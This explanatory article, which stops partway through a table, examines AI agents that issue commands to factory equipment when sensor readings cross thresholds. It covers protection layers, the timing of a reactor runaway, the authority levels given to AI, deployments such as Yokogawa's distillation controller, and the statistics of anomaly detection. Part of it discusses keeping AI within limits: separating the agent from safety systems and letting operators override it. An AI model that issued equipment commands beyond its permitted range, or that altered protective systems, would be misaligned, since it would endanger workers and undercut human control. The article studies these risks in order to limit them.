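# AI agents that act on sensor thresholds in factories: the safety risks of unsupervised decisions and how to limit them

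## What is a threshold-triggered response agent, and what already protects a factory without one?

A threshold-triggered response agent (response agent) is software that reads a factory's sensors, determines that something is abnormal and issues a command to the equipment by itself. A reading's normal range is its baseline, and the value beyond which the software reacts is its threshold. Engineers have built similar automatic reactions for decades from relays, springs and short programs. Newer agents contain a model trained on data, increasingly a large language model like those behind chatbots. Such a model can choose an action that no engineer specified.

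The danger of a bad choice by the agent depends on what other safeguards stand between a fault and an injury. A chemical plant usually has many, and following a single fault is the easiest way to see them.

### A reactor loses its cooling

Suppose a reactor is a closed steel vessel in which a chemical reaction gives off heat. Water in a jacket around the vessel carries the heat away, keeping the contents at 80 °C with a standard deviation of 1 °C. Then the cooling-water pump fails. The contents warm by 2 °C a minute, and at 120 °C the vessel ruptures. This fault is realistic. The European Commission's *MAHBulletin* (2016), which collects lessons from major accidents, lists failed cooling as the most common cause of thermal runaway, in which a reaction produces heat faster than the equipment can remove it.

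A temperature sensor in the vessel feeds the basic control system, the ordinary controllers that hold the process at chosen values called setpoints, here 80 °C. The controller compares the reading with the setpoint and moves an actuator, a device that changes the physical process, such as a valve, pump, heater or motor. Normally, if the contents run slightly warm, the controller opens the cooling valve a little further and the temperature comes back down. With the pump broken, the controller opens the valve fully but no water flows. Companies install process control mainly for economic reasons. *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), tells them to count a failure of the control system among the causes of an accident and not to count the system as a protection.

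At 90 °C an alarm sounds in the control room. An operator has to notice it, work out what has gone wrong and respond, for example by starting a standby pump. Temperature is a rather late sign of lost cooling. HSE advises plants to detect the loss as directly as possible, for instance by measuring water flow instead of checking whether the pump has stopped. A flow alarm on the example reactor would have sounded when the pump failed, five minutes before the temperature alarm.

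If the operator does not succeed, the reactor trips at 100 °C. A trip is an automatic protective shutdown, which here shuts the feed valve and opens an emergency supply of cooling water. It belongs to the safety instrumented system, a separate set of sensors, logic and actuators used only to bring the process to a safe state. If the trip shared the controller's temperature sensor and that sensor stuck at 80 °C, control and protection would fail together, and nothing on the screen would show it. HSE therefore asks for protection that is sufficiently independent of control. It also recommends actuators that move to the tripped position when they lose power or signal, such as a valve with a return spring, because actuators are often the least reliable part of a trip.

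An interlock is a fixed rule that blocks or forces an action under a stated condition, whereas a trip reacts once the process has left its safe limits. A familiar example is a machine that cannot move while its guard is open. On the reactor, an interlock could block any command to open the feed valve while no cooling water flows, whether the command came from an operator, a controller or a response agent. HSE notes that an interlock releases by itself when the condition ends, but a trip should normally stay in force until someone resets it.

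If the trip also fails, there is still physical protection. A spring holds the relief valve shut until the pressure in the vessel overcomes it, and the valve then vents the contents without electricity or software. The valve must be big enough to relieve the pressure. The European Commission describes a resin plant where an operator apparently loaded a vessel with a mixture containing 75% of the reactive ingredient instead of 50%. The vessel's safety valve could not cope with the runaway reaction that followed. The vessel burst, three people died and 11 were injured, and heavy parts landed up to a kilometre away.

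Containment walls and emergency plans provide protection outside the vessel. ABB's *Safety Jargon Buster*, a glossary from a maker of control equipment, lists plant evacuation and then emergency broadcasts to the community as the outermost measures. Engineers call each of these independent barriers a layer of protection. If one fails, the next must work, and harm follows only if they all fail. *Functional safety* (2017), the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for the process industries, nevertheless advises that an inherently safe process design is the best protection in most situations. For example, a reactor holding too little material to reach 120 °C would need far less of this protective equipment.

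### How much time the layers have

IEC (2022) defines functional safety as the part of overall safety that depends on equipment "operating correctly in response to its inputs". This includes the trip on the reactor but not the thickness of the steel, because steel doesn't respond to inputs.

The process safety time determines how fast the equipment must respond. EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, defines it in *Process Safety Time* as the period between a failure in the process or its control system and the hazardous event, if the safety function does not act. In the example reactor, the temperature would rise from 80 °C to 120 °C at 2 °C a minute, so the process safety time is 20 minutes.

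| Minutes after the pump fails | Temperature | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 °C | Cooling stops |
| 1.5 | 83 °C | Reading crosses the response agent's threshold, if the plant has one |
| 5 | 90 °C | Operator alarm |
| 10 | 100 °C | Trip |
| 20 | 120 °C | Rupture, if no layer has worked |

A response agent with its threshold at 83 °C, three standard deviations above normal, has 8.5 minutes before the trip, because the temperature must rise another 17 degrees at 2 °C a minute. The operator has 5 minutes from the alarm. If the trip fails, rupture follows 10 minutes after the trip temperature is reached. Even a working trip has only those 10 minutes to open the emergency valve, get water to the jacket and stop the contents warming before they reach 120 °C.

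An agent is commercially appealing because it could use the 8.5 minutes to prevent a trip. Even a justified trip interrupts production, and a spurious trip does so when there is no danger. Software that restored the cooling at 84 °C would avoid the shutdown, and it would start 3.5 minutes before the operator heard anything.

These figures overstate the time available, however, because a real runaway speeds up. According to the European Commission, heat removal rises only linearly with temperature, while heat production rises exponentially. Suppose the reactor's warming started at the same 2 °C a minute but doubled in speed with every further 10 °C. The agent would then have about 4 minutes before the trip instead of 8.5, and the operator less than 2 instead of 5. The time from trip temperature to rupture would shrink from 10 minutes to about 80 seconds. The example uses a steady rate to keep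 the arithmetic easy, but in a real runaway each minute of delay allows a larger temperature rise than the minute before.

A response should take the plant to a safe state, a condition in which the hazard is absent or held in check. For a mechanical press, that may mean standing still with the power off. IEC (2003), the first edition of the process-industry standard, notes that some safe states last only as long as something continuously controls the process. In the reactor, for example, the chemicals go on reacting after the power is cut, and the vessel stays safe only while emergency cooling runs. HSE warns that active protections like this depend heavily on supplies of electricity, air and water. So an agent or an operator can't use "switch everything off" as a fallback everywhere.

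### Where an agent sits in the plant

Engineers commonly describe a factory's computers with the Purdue model, which sorts them into levels from the machinery up to the offices. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), a joint guide from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, matches these levels with typical uses of AI.

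| Level | What is there | On the example reactor | Typical AI use, according to CISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, field devices | Sensors and actuators | Temperature sensor, cooling valve | Source of data for models |
| 1, local controllers | Programmable controllers | Controller holding 80 °C | Small pre-trained models, for example to detect anomalies |
| 2, local supervision | Operator screens, supervisory control | Control-room display and alarm | Early signs of equipment faults |
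| 3, site | Production management, archives of readings | Temperature history of all reactors | Maintenance forecasts, advice to operators |
| 4 and 5, business | Company networks | Orders and planning | Language models and agents for workflow and analysis |

CISA finds predictive machine learning mostly at levels 0 to 3 and language models mostly at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. Unlike most language-model agents, a response agent has to send commands to the lower levels, even though its software may run on a site server at level 3 or higher. On the example reactor, it would read the temperature through the supervisory system and write a new setpoint there, and the level 1 controller would move the valve. CISA urges caution with AI that directly influences control in this way, because problems can escalate before operators notice them.

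In this position the agent is part of control, not protection, so HSE's rule about control systems seems to require the trip's designers to have allowed for how often the agent's mistakes will trigger it. The safety instrumented system should be separate from the whole chain, and the agent should have no way to change it.

### Trip, programmed rule and agent

A hard-wired trip, a programmed rule and a learning agent can all act without a person's approval when a reading crosses a threshold, but trusting one is very different from trusting another.

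A hard-wired trip links one condition to one action, so its response is fixed in advance. IEC (2022) gives a model specification in which a certain valve should open in 2 seconds when the pressure in a vessel rises to 2.6 bar. The logic is also easy to test. If three sensors vote and any two can trigger the trip, each sensor is either above or below the limit, which makes eight combinations, four of which should cause a trip. A technician can confirm what the logic will do by trying all eight in a morning and watching the valve. The valve could still fail later because parts wear out, so HSE asks for repeated end-to-end tests.

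A programmed rule runs on a controller at level 1 or 2 and may be far more elaborate. For example, if the temperature passes 85 °C and the standby pump is available, the controller starts the pump, waits 30 seconds, and reduces the feed if there is still no flow. The controller repeatedly reads its inputs, runs the program and sets its outputs. As Liu, Wang and colleagues observe in *From AI-assisted to AI-native Industrial Control* (2026), it carries out a largely fixed task once engineers have commissioned it. It can produce only the responses that the programmer wrote or that a formula chosen by the programmer allows. Engineers can sometimes test every combination of inputs. A rule with 20 on-off inputs has 1,048,576 combinations, and a test rig that ran 100 of them a second would finish in about three hours. If the rule uses timers or counters, its output depends on past inputs as well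 as present ones, and engineers have to test selected sequences or use mathematical proof instead.

IEC (2003) classifies programming languages by how much of this freedom they allow. In a fixed program language, the user can only adjust a few parameters, such as an alarm level. In a limited variability language, the user combines ready-made functions. In a full variability language such as C++, a programmer can write almost anything. The 2017 edition covers users' programs of the first two kinds and refers anyone working in a full variability language to a separate standard for safety software. Yet even a C++ program is text that someone wrote and others can inspect line by line.

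A learning agent has no such text for the decision itself, which comes from numerical weights adjusted during training. A conventional machine-learning model with frozen weights will normally return the same answer to the same readings, but there are too many possible readings to test them all, and a model that keeps learning in service is no longer the one engineers tested. A language-model agent also takes in free text, such as alarm messages and maintenance notes, and composes a new response each time (a later section explains how). CISA notes that developers usually build some randomness into language models, so the same input can produce different outputs. If such an agent controls ten setpoints with 20 permitted values each, it can choose among roughly ten trillion combinations, not counting the order in which it makes the changes.

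| | Hard-wired trip | Programmed rule | Learning or language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| How fixed is the response? | Completely | Fixed by the program | Chosen case by case |
| How many responses are possible? | Usually one | Those the program allows | As many as its access to equipment allows |
| Can engineers test it exhaustively? | Yes, for the logic | Sometimes, if the program is small and has little memory | No, apart from very narrow models |

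A plant can control the number of responses in the last column. An agent that can only issue the commands "start the standby pump" and "call the operator" has two responses, however large its model is, and engineers can examine the effect of each in advance. But they cannot test every case to establish when the agent will choose each one.

Automation can be safe without human review of each action. Nobody should have to approve the trip at 100 °C, and a valve that must open in 2 seconds leaves no time to ask. Removing the person from such actions improved safety, and it was possible because people had reviewed the response earlier, when they specified and tested it. The agent's open-ended choice of action is new. HSE's guidance, written many years before language models, already treated the use of a learning system for direct process control as "novel" and in need of its own risk assessment.

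Some designers try to avoid having the AI make open-ended choices at the moment of action. Liu and colleagues describe direct real-time control by AI as "fraught with risk" and propose an agent that writes and installs a control program, after which ordinary deterministic logic drives the actuators. In their demonstration the agent did this for a small sorting line without manual help, although three coloured lights stood in for the conveyor motor, the sensor and the robot arm. Engineers can read and test such a program, but the approach helps only if a person or other software does test it before it runs. On the example reactor, an agent that began writing at 83 °C would have 8.5 minutes to write the program, have it tested and install it.

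## How much do factories let AI act without approval today?

Some plants already let machine-learning software move valves and switch cooling equipment without human approval. The best-documented cases are controllers trained for one narrow task that work alongside the site's existing safeguards. Language-model agents mostly give advice, fetch data or work inside planning software. Most public evidence on both types of system comes from the companies that sell or run them.

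### Three levels of authority

An agent's authority level is what it may do without a person. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026), a framework for checking the actions that language models propose in industry, distinguishes three levels. An advisory model may explain, recommend and suggest calling someone, but may not issue an executable command. A supervised model may propose limited corrective actions, which a person must approve. A constrained autonomous model needs no approval for each action, but it must stay within a predefined set of commands and a fixed operating range.

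Suppose the cooling pump fails on the example reactor and the temperature passes 83 °C. An advisory agent tells the operator that the water has stopped flowing and recommends starting the standby pump. A supervised agent prepares the start command and waits for the operator to confirm it. A constrained autonomous agent starts the pump itself, but it can't operate the feed valve if engineers left that valve off the list of equipment it may control.

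Under this scheme, an agent's authority may shrink during an incident, for example because a sensor has become unreliable, but it can't grow because of a request in the model's output. Misra and colleagues also warn against treating a good result in their tests as permission to deploy. They wrote the levels for language models, but older learning controllers fit them too.

### Google's data-centre cooling

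The best-known early case comes from data centres, whose cooling plant resembles a factory's. In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended changes to the cooling equipment, and operators vetted each recommendation and carried it out themselves. Two years later Google let the software act directly at several sites. It managed fans, ventilation and other equipment, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018).

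*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes an AI system that controlled data centre cooling. Every five minutes, cloud software read thousands of sensors, and neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use. The software discarded low-confidence actions, then chose the combination predicted to use the least energy while meeting the operators' safety constraints. A local control system checked the instructions against its own constraints before carrying them out.

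Operators could turn off AI control at any time, and conventional on-site rules then took over. If the AI broke a safety constraint, the system automatically switched to a neutral state. The developers also limited the AI to a narrow operating range, accepting smaller energy savings. Cooling efficiency was 12% better than the historical baseline when autonomous control began and about 30% better nine months later.

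Google reported that the 2016 system cut cooling energy by up to 40%. According to Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026), this is still the industry's best-known benchmark, but such figures are not always comparable and may reveal little about what another site would save.

Later trials in commercial buildings produced smaller savings under better test conditions. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo et al., 2022) reports savings of about 9% and 13% at two sites run with the equipment company Trane. In reinforcement learning, software learns from a score for the results of its actions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) places the 9% at a university campus and the 13% at a mixed-use building with shops, flats and a clinic, both measured in live comparisons with the usual control. The agent chose setpoints for the existing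 controllers to follow and handed control back when it had no safe action available. The survey counts these trials as two field experiments, not a lasting rollout. It does not count Google's data centres as a confirmed use of reinforcement learning, because it would need a public primary source showing that the controller worked this way.

### A distillation column in Japan

The leading factory case is a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, formerly owned by JSR and now by ENEOS Materials. One of its distillation columns separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances with similar boiling points. The plant has to keep the liquid in the column at a suitable level while using as much waste heat as possible, and a sudden shower can upset the balance. Conventional controllers couldn't manage this, so operators set two valves by hand.

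The control-equipment maker Yokogawa and JSR let a reinforcement-learning controller take over the valves in stages. Yokogawa (2022) describes training it on a simulator built from the plant's design data, then comparing its choices with past operating records, including periods when something had gone wrong. The companies next tested it on live data and checked whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions. *"A world's first" is now routine*, Yokogawa's undated account of the project with staff interviews, says operators typed the proposed valve settings into the control system themselves at this stage. After these checks, the AI controlled the valves directly for 35 days (840 hours), from 17 January to 21 February 2022. The whole project took 18 months.

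Yokogawa reports that people basically only had to monitor the AI during those 35 days. The plant's existing interlocks stayed in place, and staff could stop the AI and return to normal control. The companies had also planned how to respond if it malfunctioned. Staff told Yokogawa that the controller keeps the liquid within 5% of its target level and that they hope to tighten this to about 2%. The 5% figure seems to describe the controller's performance more than a limit that would block a bad command.

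Not every operator who could take over from the AI felt free to do so. One staff member recalls several phone calls from operators asking whether it was all right to stop the AI. They were nervous because it moved the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. An operator who phones for permission first has less time to respond.

After nearly a year of testing, ENEOS Materials formally adopted the controller in March 2023. Yokogawa (2023) claims that it used 40% less steam than manual control and ran stably while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C over the year. The company also says that the same AI model could stay in use after the plant was modified during a maintenance shutdown. However, its account of the project describes a new version that went into operation after that shutdown, in April 2022. A model trained before a plant is modified may work less well afterward, and the two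 accounts leave it unclear how much retraining this change required.

Yokogawa has since moved to a larger and more hazardous site. In October 2025 it announced that several AI agents were directly controlling the removal of acid gases from natural gas at Aramco's Fadhili plant in Saudi Arabia (Yokogawa, 2025). The rollout had three phases and again began with a simulator. First results showed that the plant used 10% to 15% less steam and amine (the liquid that absorbs the acid gases), but a detailed evaluation was still under way. The plant's interlocks remained intact, according to Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant*. AI functions then became standard in the company's main control system, on sale from 19 November 2026, according to Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026). This makes the technology easier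 to buy, but customers may never switch it on.

Food factories have begun to use autonomous control as well. Rockwell Automation (2026) describes software by its partner Actemium that chooses and applies combinations of compressors, condensers and evaporators for a producer of frozen chips. Rockwell claims a 17% gain in energy efficiency, worth about $130,000 a year per site. It doesn't explain in the announcement what limits the software has or how staff override it.

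All these systems are constrained autonomous, but they adjust equipment continuously during ordinary production, whereas a response agent acts because something has gone wrong. The cooling systems even gave up control when they had no safe options left, which is the reverse of what a response agent is meant to do.

The Yokkaichi trial is good evidence that the AI can handle weather and steady production, but much weaker evidence that it can handle a failed pump. If a serious fault occurs at random about once a year, an 840-hour trial has only about a 9% chance of including one. The chance rises to about 63% over a full year, but Yokogawa reports that no problems occurred in the longer test either. So the published record contains no serious equipment failure that the AI had to handle.

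### What language-model agents do in 2026

Language-model agents near machinery usually give advice. In July, Emerson (2026), a large maker of control systems, introduced five AI agents for power and water plants. They analyse alarms, look for root causes and recommend actions, while operators stay in control. In December, Emerson (2026) announced agents that carry out tasks for a user, but these work inside software for process simulation and refinery planning.

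Arkema, a chemical producer with 155 sites, uses AI to spot weak signals and explore what-if scenarios. Laure-Hélène Duchêne, a technology director there, said in October 2026 that the company limits AI to recommendations for now and leaves the final decision to people, according to Alliancy's *Arkema, Lesaffre et Technip Energies misent sur la donnée*.

The data-software company HighByte offers manual, AI-assisted and fully autonomous modes. IIoT World's *How Much Should Factory AI Do on Its Own?*, an article sponsored by HighByte, reports that customers use the assisted mode in production. In that mode, the AI proposes about 80% of the work of configuring the software that moves factory data, and an operator accepts or rejects each change. The AI has no authority over machines. HighByte's technology chief, Aron Semle, said of the autonomous mode, "I don't think we're totally ready for it."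 At the drug maker Bayer, an agent retrieves production reports on request. At the eye-care company Alcon, HighByte's software supplies data for predictive maintenance and quality monitoring in a contact-lens plant.

IIoT World explains factories' caution by suggesting that a language model asked the same question a thousand times will give a different and probably wrong answer at least once. That figure is a rule of thumb rather than a measurement, but at that error rate, an agent that made a decision every five minutes, as Google's cooling system did, would make about two mistakes a week.

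The most ambitious recent design is a blueprint that the chipmaker Nvidia published in November for a "factory manager" agent that directs more specialised agents (NVIDIA, 2026). In its example, a camera system on a circuit-board line reports a defect. One agent inspects the board again, another sends a robot to take it for rework, and a third investigates the cause and writes a report. The developers who install the system define which decisions need an operator's review. However, Nvidia demonstrated the robot agent with simulation software and offers the blueprint only as early access. At a Siemens electronics factory in Erlangen, agents built with the blueprint simulate production plans for rush orders, which does not involve controlling equipment.

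| System | Authority level | What it can affect | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google cooling | Advisory in 2016, constrained autonomous by 2018 | Data-centre cooling equipment | In use at several sites in 2018 |
| Yokkaichi column | Constrained autonomous | Two valves | Adopted in 2023 |
| Fadhili gas plant | Constrained autonomous | Acid gas removal | Running, under evaluation in October 2025 |
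| Actemium refrigeration | Constrained autonomous | Choice of cooling machines | In use, extending to more sites |
| Emerson's power and water agents | Advisory | Recommendations to operators | Release in phases from 2026 |
| HighByte's assisted mode | Supervised | Data configuration | In production |
| Nvidia's blueprint | Set by the developer | Inspection, robots, reports | Early access |

No language-model product in the table has been documented sending commands to process equipment in production without approval. Some companies may run agents that do this without publicising them.

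### How common autonomous control is

None of these accounts includes the share of factories that let AI act alone. When Yokogawa announced the Yokkaichi adoption in March 2023, it cited a search of public sources by the research firm IoT Analytics that had found no earlier formal adoption of reinforcement learning for direct control of a plant. Such a search would miss unpublicised systems, but the result suggests that the practice was very rare as recently as 2023.

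Yokogawa also surveyed 534 decision makers at 390 manufacturing companies in 2021, and 42% expected the use of AI to optimise plant processes to significantly affect industrial autonomy within three years. These expectations don't show how many plants had installed such AI. The trade publication TechTarget says that adoption of agents in production is limited and that they coordinate work more than they control it. It cites a 2026 study of companies that struggled to verify agents' work and cope with inconsistent outputs, but the study was qualitative, so it can't be used to estimate an adoption rate.

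### Why companies want to remove the approval step

Approving every action is a lot of work when there are many. A system that makes one recommendation every five minutes produces 96 in an eight-hour shift. Google's operators told the developers that the recommendation system took too much effort and supervision, which Gamble and Gao say led to direct control. People are also slow at some of these tasks. Staff at Yokkaichi say that a person can't operate the two valves at the same time but the AI can.

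Night shifts add to the cost. Yokogawa says one benefit of its controller is that experienced operators no longer have to control the valves by hand around the clock. Keeping one such post filled for all 168 hours of the week takes more than four people working 40 hours each.

Those people are also getting harder to find. Masataka Masutani, who managed production technology at JSR, spoke of an ageing workforce with too few replacements, and Rockwell Automation points to a shortage of refrigeration specialists. Operators who remain may face hundreds of alerts at once when a plant is in trouble, according to Emerson. Unplanned downtime also costs an average large plant in the surveyed sectors $253 million a year, according to a Siemens estimate quoted by NVIDIA.

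Not all of these problems require autonomy. Emerson's agent for handling floods of alarms ranks them and leaves the operator in charge. The effort of constant approval is a strong argument for letting software make hundreds of small adjustments on its own. It is a weak argument for a response agent that acts a few times a year, where the case for autonomy depends on speed and staffing. On the example reactor, an alert operator needs only a few seconds of the 8.5 minutes between the agent's threshold and the trip to approve an action. At three in the morning, with one person watching several reactors, approval could take much longer.

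## How does an agent decide that a reading is abnormal, and how often is it wrong?

A response agent built on a language model usually relies on older, simpler software to detect abnormal readings. In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) built a simulated chemical plant in which a statistical monitor checks the sensors and language-model agents then choose a response. In *From Detection to Action*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) likewise pass the results of trained monitoring models to their agents. The monitor's errors therefore affect the agent's response. The agent can produce a sensible plan for a false alarm, and it isn't triggered when the monitor misses a real fault.

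### From a fixed limit to a learned model

In the simplest test, the agent reacts whenever the reading x exceeds a fixed limit L. On the example reactor, L is 90 °C for the operator alarm and 100 °C for the trip. Engineers set such limits from what the equipment can withstand, and anyone can check them. A fixed limit misses every fault that doesn't push the reading above L. It also stays the same whatever the vessel is being used for, although 80 °C is normal during production and abnormal when operators have shut the vessel down for cleaning.

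A three-sigma limit comes from data instead. A reading x is abnormal if |x − μ| > 3σ, where μ is the mean of normal readings and σ is their standard deviation. For the reactor, the limits are 77 °C and 83 °C, and the agent uses the upper one as its threshold. If the readings follow a normal distribution, only 0.27% of them fall outside the limits by chance. But a factory with 200 independent sensors, each reporting once a minute, collects 288,000 readings a day, and 0.27% of those is about 778 false alarms. The reactor's temperature sensor alone would read above 83 °C by chance about twice a day.

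The three-sigma test also judges each reading alone, which makes it slow to find a small, lasting shift. Suppose the reactor starts running at 81 °C. Each reading then has a 2.3% chance of exceeding 83 °C, so the first alarm takes 44 minutes on average. A cumulative-sum chart adds up small deviations:

S = max(0, previous S + x − μ − k), with an alarm when S > h

With the common settings k = 0.5σ and h = 5σ, S grows by about half a degree a minute after the shift, and the alarm comes after roughly 10 minutes. The chart gives slightly fewer false alarms than the 83 °C limit. A moving-average chart works on the same principle, comparing the mean of the last n readings with the limits μ ± 3σ/√n. Averaging nine readings narrows the reactor's limits to 79 °C and 81 °C.

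Neither chart can detect a fault while the controller is compensating for it. If the cooling jacket slowly clogs, the controller opens the water valve further, and the temperature stays at 80 °C until the valve is fully open. To find this fault earlier, the agent has to look at several sensors together.

Principal component analysis (PCA) does so by finding the few patterns in which a plant's sensors normally vary together. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, dates its use in process monitoring to the early 1990s. Engineers fit the patterns to a period of normal operation and then calculate two numbers for each new set of readings:

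- T² = t₁²/λ₁ + t₂²/λ₂ + …, where each t is the plant's position along one pattern and λ is that position's normal variance. A high value means an unusually large movement of a familiar kind.
- Q = ‖x − x̂‖², the squared distance between the actual readings x and the nearest readings x̂ that the patterns can reproduce. A high value means that the sensors no longer agree in the usual way.

On the reactor, a wider valve opening normally brings more water. Suppose the two measurements have a correlation of 0.95, and one morning the valve is 1.5 standard deviations more open than usual while the flow is 1.5 below. Both readings are well inside three-sigma limits, but the gap between them is about 9.5 standard deviations from normal, so Q flags the abnormality at once. PCA does not identify the clogged jacket as the cause, because a faulty flow meter would produce the same Q. PCA also assumes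 straight-line relationships and a single normal way of running.

Learned detectors can handle curved relationships. The most common type is the autoencoder, a neural network that compresses the readings into fewer numbers and then tries to reconstruct them. Engineers train it on normal data, so it should reconstruct abnormal readings badly. The score is again ‖x − x̂‖². *Product-Aware Deep Autoencoders for Robust Process Monitoring in Multi-Product Cyber-Physical Systems* (Islam and Carden, 2026) sets the alarm threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores on normal data, so about 5% of normal samples exceed it. The simulated plant in the paper produces a sample every three minutes, so this threshold would cause about 24 false alarms a day.

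An autoencoder can miss a fault that was present in its training data and raise an alarm at a harmless condition that was not. Under favourable conditions it can still be very accurate. In *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Process-Complex Industrial Time Series*, Krasnikov, Meitz and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on 334 production runs from 118 real machines and tested them on 46 other runs, 22 of them abnormal. Their best autoencoder design reached an average F1 score of 0.991. F1 combines precision (the share of alarms that are right) with recall (the share of faults found), and 1 is perfect. An isolation forest, a simpler method that flags readings that are easy to separate from the rest, scored 0.120 and never found more than four of the 22. However, the researchers chose each detector's threshold afterwards, using the labelled test runs, whereas a factory has to choose its threshold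 before the fault happens.

Language models can also build the detector. In *Plan First, Judge Later, Run Better*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) had a team of agents select and program a detection method for each dataset. They measured the chance that an abnormal sample would score higher than a normal one, which would be 0.5 by guessing. Their system reached 0.87 and 0.84 on two sets of time series, against 0.52 and 0.58 for an earlier agent. This is a large improvement in how well the detector ranks samples, but the threshold for calling a reading abnormal still has to be chosen.

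### Waiting before reacting

A deadband, one of engineers' three old remedies for alarms caused by noise, separates the value that starts an alarm from the value that ends it. If the reactor's alarm starts at 83 °C and ends only below 81 °C, a reading that wavers around 83 °C produces one alarm instead of many. For a response agent, this can prevent a pump from starting and stopping repeatedly, but it doesn't prevent the first false alarm.

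A time delay requires the reading to stay beyond the limit for a set period, such as 60 seconds. A persistence check counts samples, for example two in a row or three of the last five. If an alarm required two readings in a row beyond the same limit, the 778 daily false alarms from the 200 sensors would fall to about one. This assumes successive readings are independent. In practice, one warm minute tends to be followed by another, so the reduction is smaller.

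Waiting for repeated high readings delays the response. When the example reactor loses its cooling, readings taken once a minute show 84, 86 and 88 °C after two, three and four minutes. An agent that waits for three high readings starts to respond at minute four, two minutes after the first high reading and six minutes before the trip. In the accelerating runaway described earlier, the reactor goes from 83 °C to the trip in about four minutes, so the same two-minute wait would use up half of that time.

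*InletScope* (2026), a study of pressure monitoring in engine air inlets, points out that an alarm already active when a fault begins provides no new signal. If an agent starts work only when an alarm switches on, a false alarm that nobody has cleared could leave it idle during a real fault.

### Why most alarms can be false

A detector's accuracy says little about how often its alarms are right unless one also knows how rare faults are. Take a detector that catches 99% of faults and raises a false alarm in 1% of normal intervals, and suppose a fault is present in 1 of 10,000 intervals. Among a million intervals, 100 contain a fault, and the detector catches 99 of them. It also raises 9,999 false alarms in the 999,900 normal intervals. The share of alarms that are right is therefore

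99 / (99 + 9,999) = 0.98%

or about one in a hundred. Improving detection from 99% to 100% would barely change this. To be right half the time, the detector would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.01%, a hundred times lower.

Blakely converts such rates into a daily workload. A detector that makes a decision every 30 seconds makes 2,880 a day, so a false-positive rate of 1% produces about 29 false alarms a day, and 0.1% about three. Three a day may be tolerable for an operator who glances at a screen, although floods of alarms wear down attention, but it is a lot for an agent that moves a valve each time. Even at 0.1%, a plant with one serious fault a year would have about 1,050 false alarms for each real fault. The false alarms would probably come in clusters, so there would be fewer separate interruptions.

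If a second detector with the same error rates, working from different information, also raises an alarm, the chance of a real fault rises from about 1% to about 49%. A third alarm from another such detector would raise it to 99%. On the reactor, an agent could require low water flow as well as high temperature before it acts. These figures assume that the detectors fail for unrelated reasons, but sensors often fail for the same reason.

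### When the sensor is wrong

All these calculations assume that the reading reflects actual conditions in the plant. The faults below are harder to deal with than noise because they can last for months. In each case, the controller and the agent share one temperature sensor.

| Sensor fault | Effect on the example reactor | What can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Stuck | Display stays at 80 °C while the contents heat up | The usual small fluctuations disappear |
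| Biased, 5 °C too low | Controller holds the display at 80 °C, so the contents are at 85 °C | A second sensor disagrees |
| Drifting, down 0.1 °C a week | The same 5 °C error builds up in about a year | The gap from a second sensor slowly widens |
| Miscalibrated, showing 90% of the true value | The 83 °C threshold is reached at a true 92 °C | A calibration check at two temperatures |
| Replaced by a default value | After a lost connection, software supplies the last good value or zero | A quality flag sent with the reading |

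A biased sensor is especially hard to detect because the controller adjusts the plant until the biased reading matches the target. The display shows a steady 80 °C even though the true temperature is different, and a chart of that reading alone can't reveal the error. A default reading of zero is also dangerous because an agent could mistake it for severe cold and cut the cooling.

Blakely found that a detector based only on how fast readings change ranked a frozen sensor as less suspicious than a healthy one, because a healthy sensor's readings always contain some noise. Detectors that compare levels easily caught the fault when the sensor froze far from its normal value. But a sensor frozen at a normal reading of 80 °C would pass a level test on that sensor, so the plant also needs to check for missing noise or for disagreement with other measurements.

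A stuck gauge contributed to the explosion at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, England, in December 2005. According to the Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the official report by Britain's safety and environmental regulators, petrol began to flow into Tank 912 at 18:50 on a Saturday. At 03:05 the next morning, the level display stopped rising, but the tank kept filling. The gauge had three high-level alarms, all set above the value at which it had stuck, so none could sound. Supervisors in the control room relied on those alarms to know when to act.

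A separate high-level switch, which should have shut the incoming pipelines and sounded a final alarm, also didn't work. Its test lever needed a padlock to hold it in the working position, but the contractor's staff apparently thought the padlock was there to prevent tampering and left it off. Petrol was overflowing by 05:37, two and a half hours after the gauge stuck. More than 250,000 litres escaped, and the vapour exploded shortly after 06:01. Nobody died, but IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, reports that 43 people had minor injuries and about 2,000 were evacuated.

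A response agent with thresholds on that gauge would have done nothing, however good its model was. An agent that compared the level with the inflow might have noticed that the level was not rising as petrol flowed in. The Competent Authority reports that later versions of the gauging software could raise an alarm for this kind of mismatch. But the supervisors at Buncefield had no direct access to the flow rate of the pipeline filling Tank 912, and they did not know that it had risen from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour shortly before the explosion. An agent with only the supervisors' data would not have had the flow rate either.

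The gauge had also stuck 14 times since the end of August. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle, and they did not always log the fault. Software that recorded each sensor's failures could have marked this gauge as unreliable weeks earlier.

### Two out of three

A common defence is to install three sensors and react only if at least two are beyond the limit. Suppose each has a probability p of giving a false high reading during some period. If the sensors fail independently, the probability of a false trip is

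3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

With p = 1%, this comes to 0.03%, about 1/34 of the rate for a single sensor. The same formula gives the chance that two or more sensors miss a real fault. Other voting rules lower one of these probabilities but raise the other.

| Rule | False trip, if each sensor has a 1% chance | Missed fault, if each sensor has a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | 1% |
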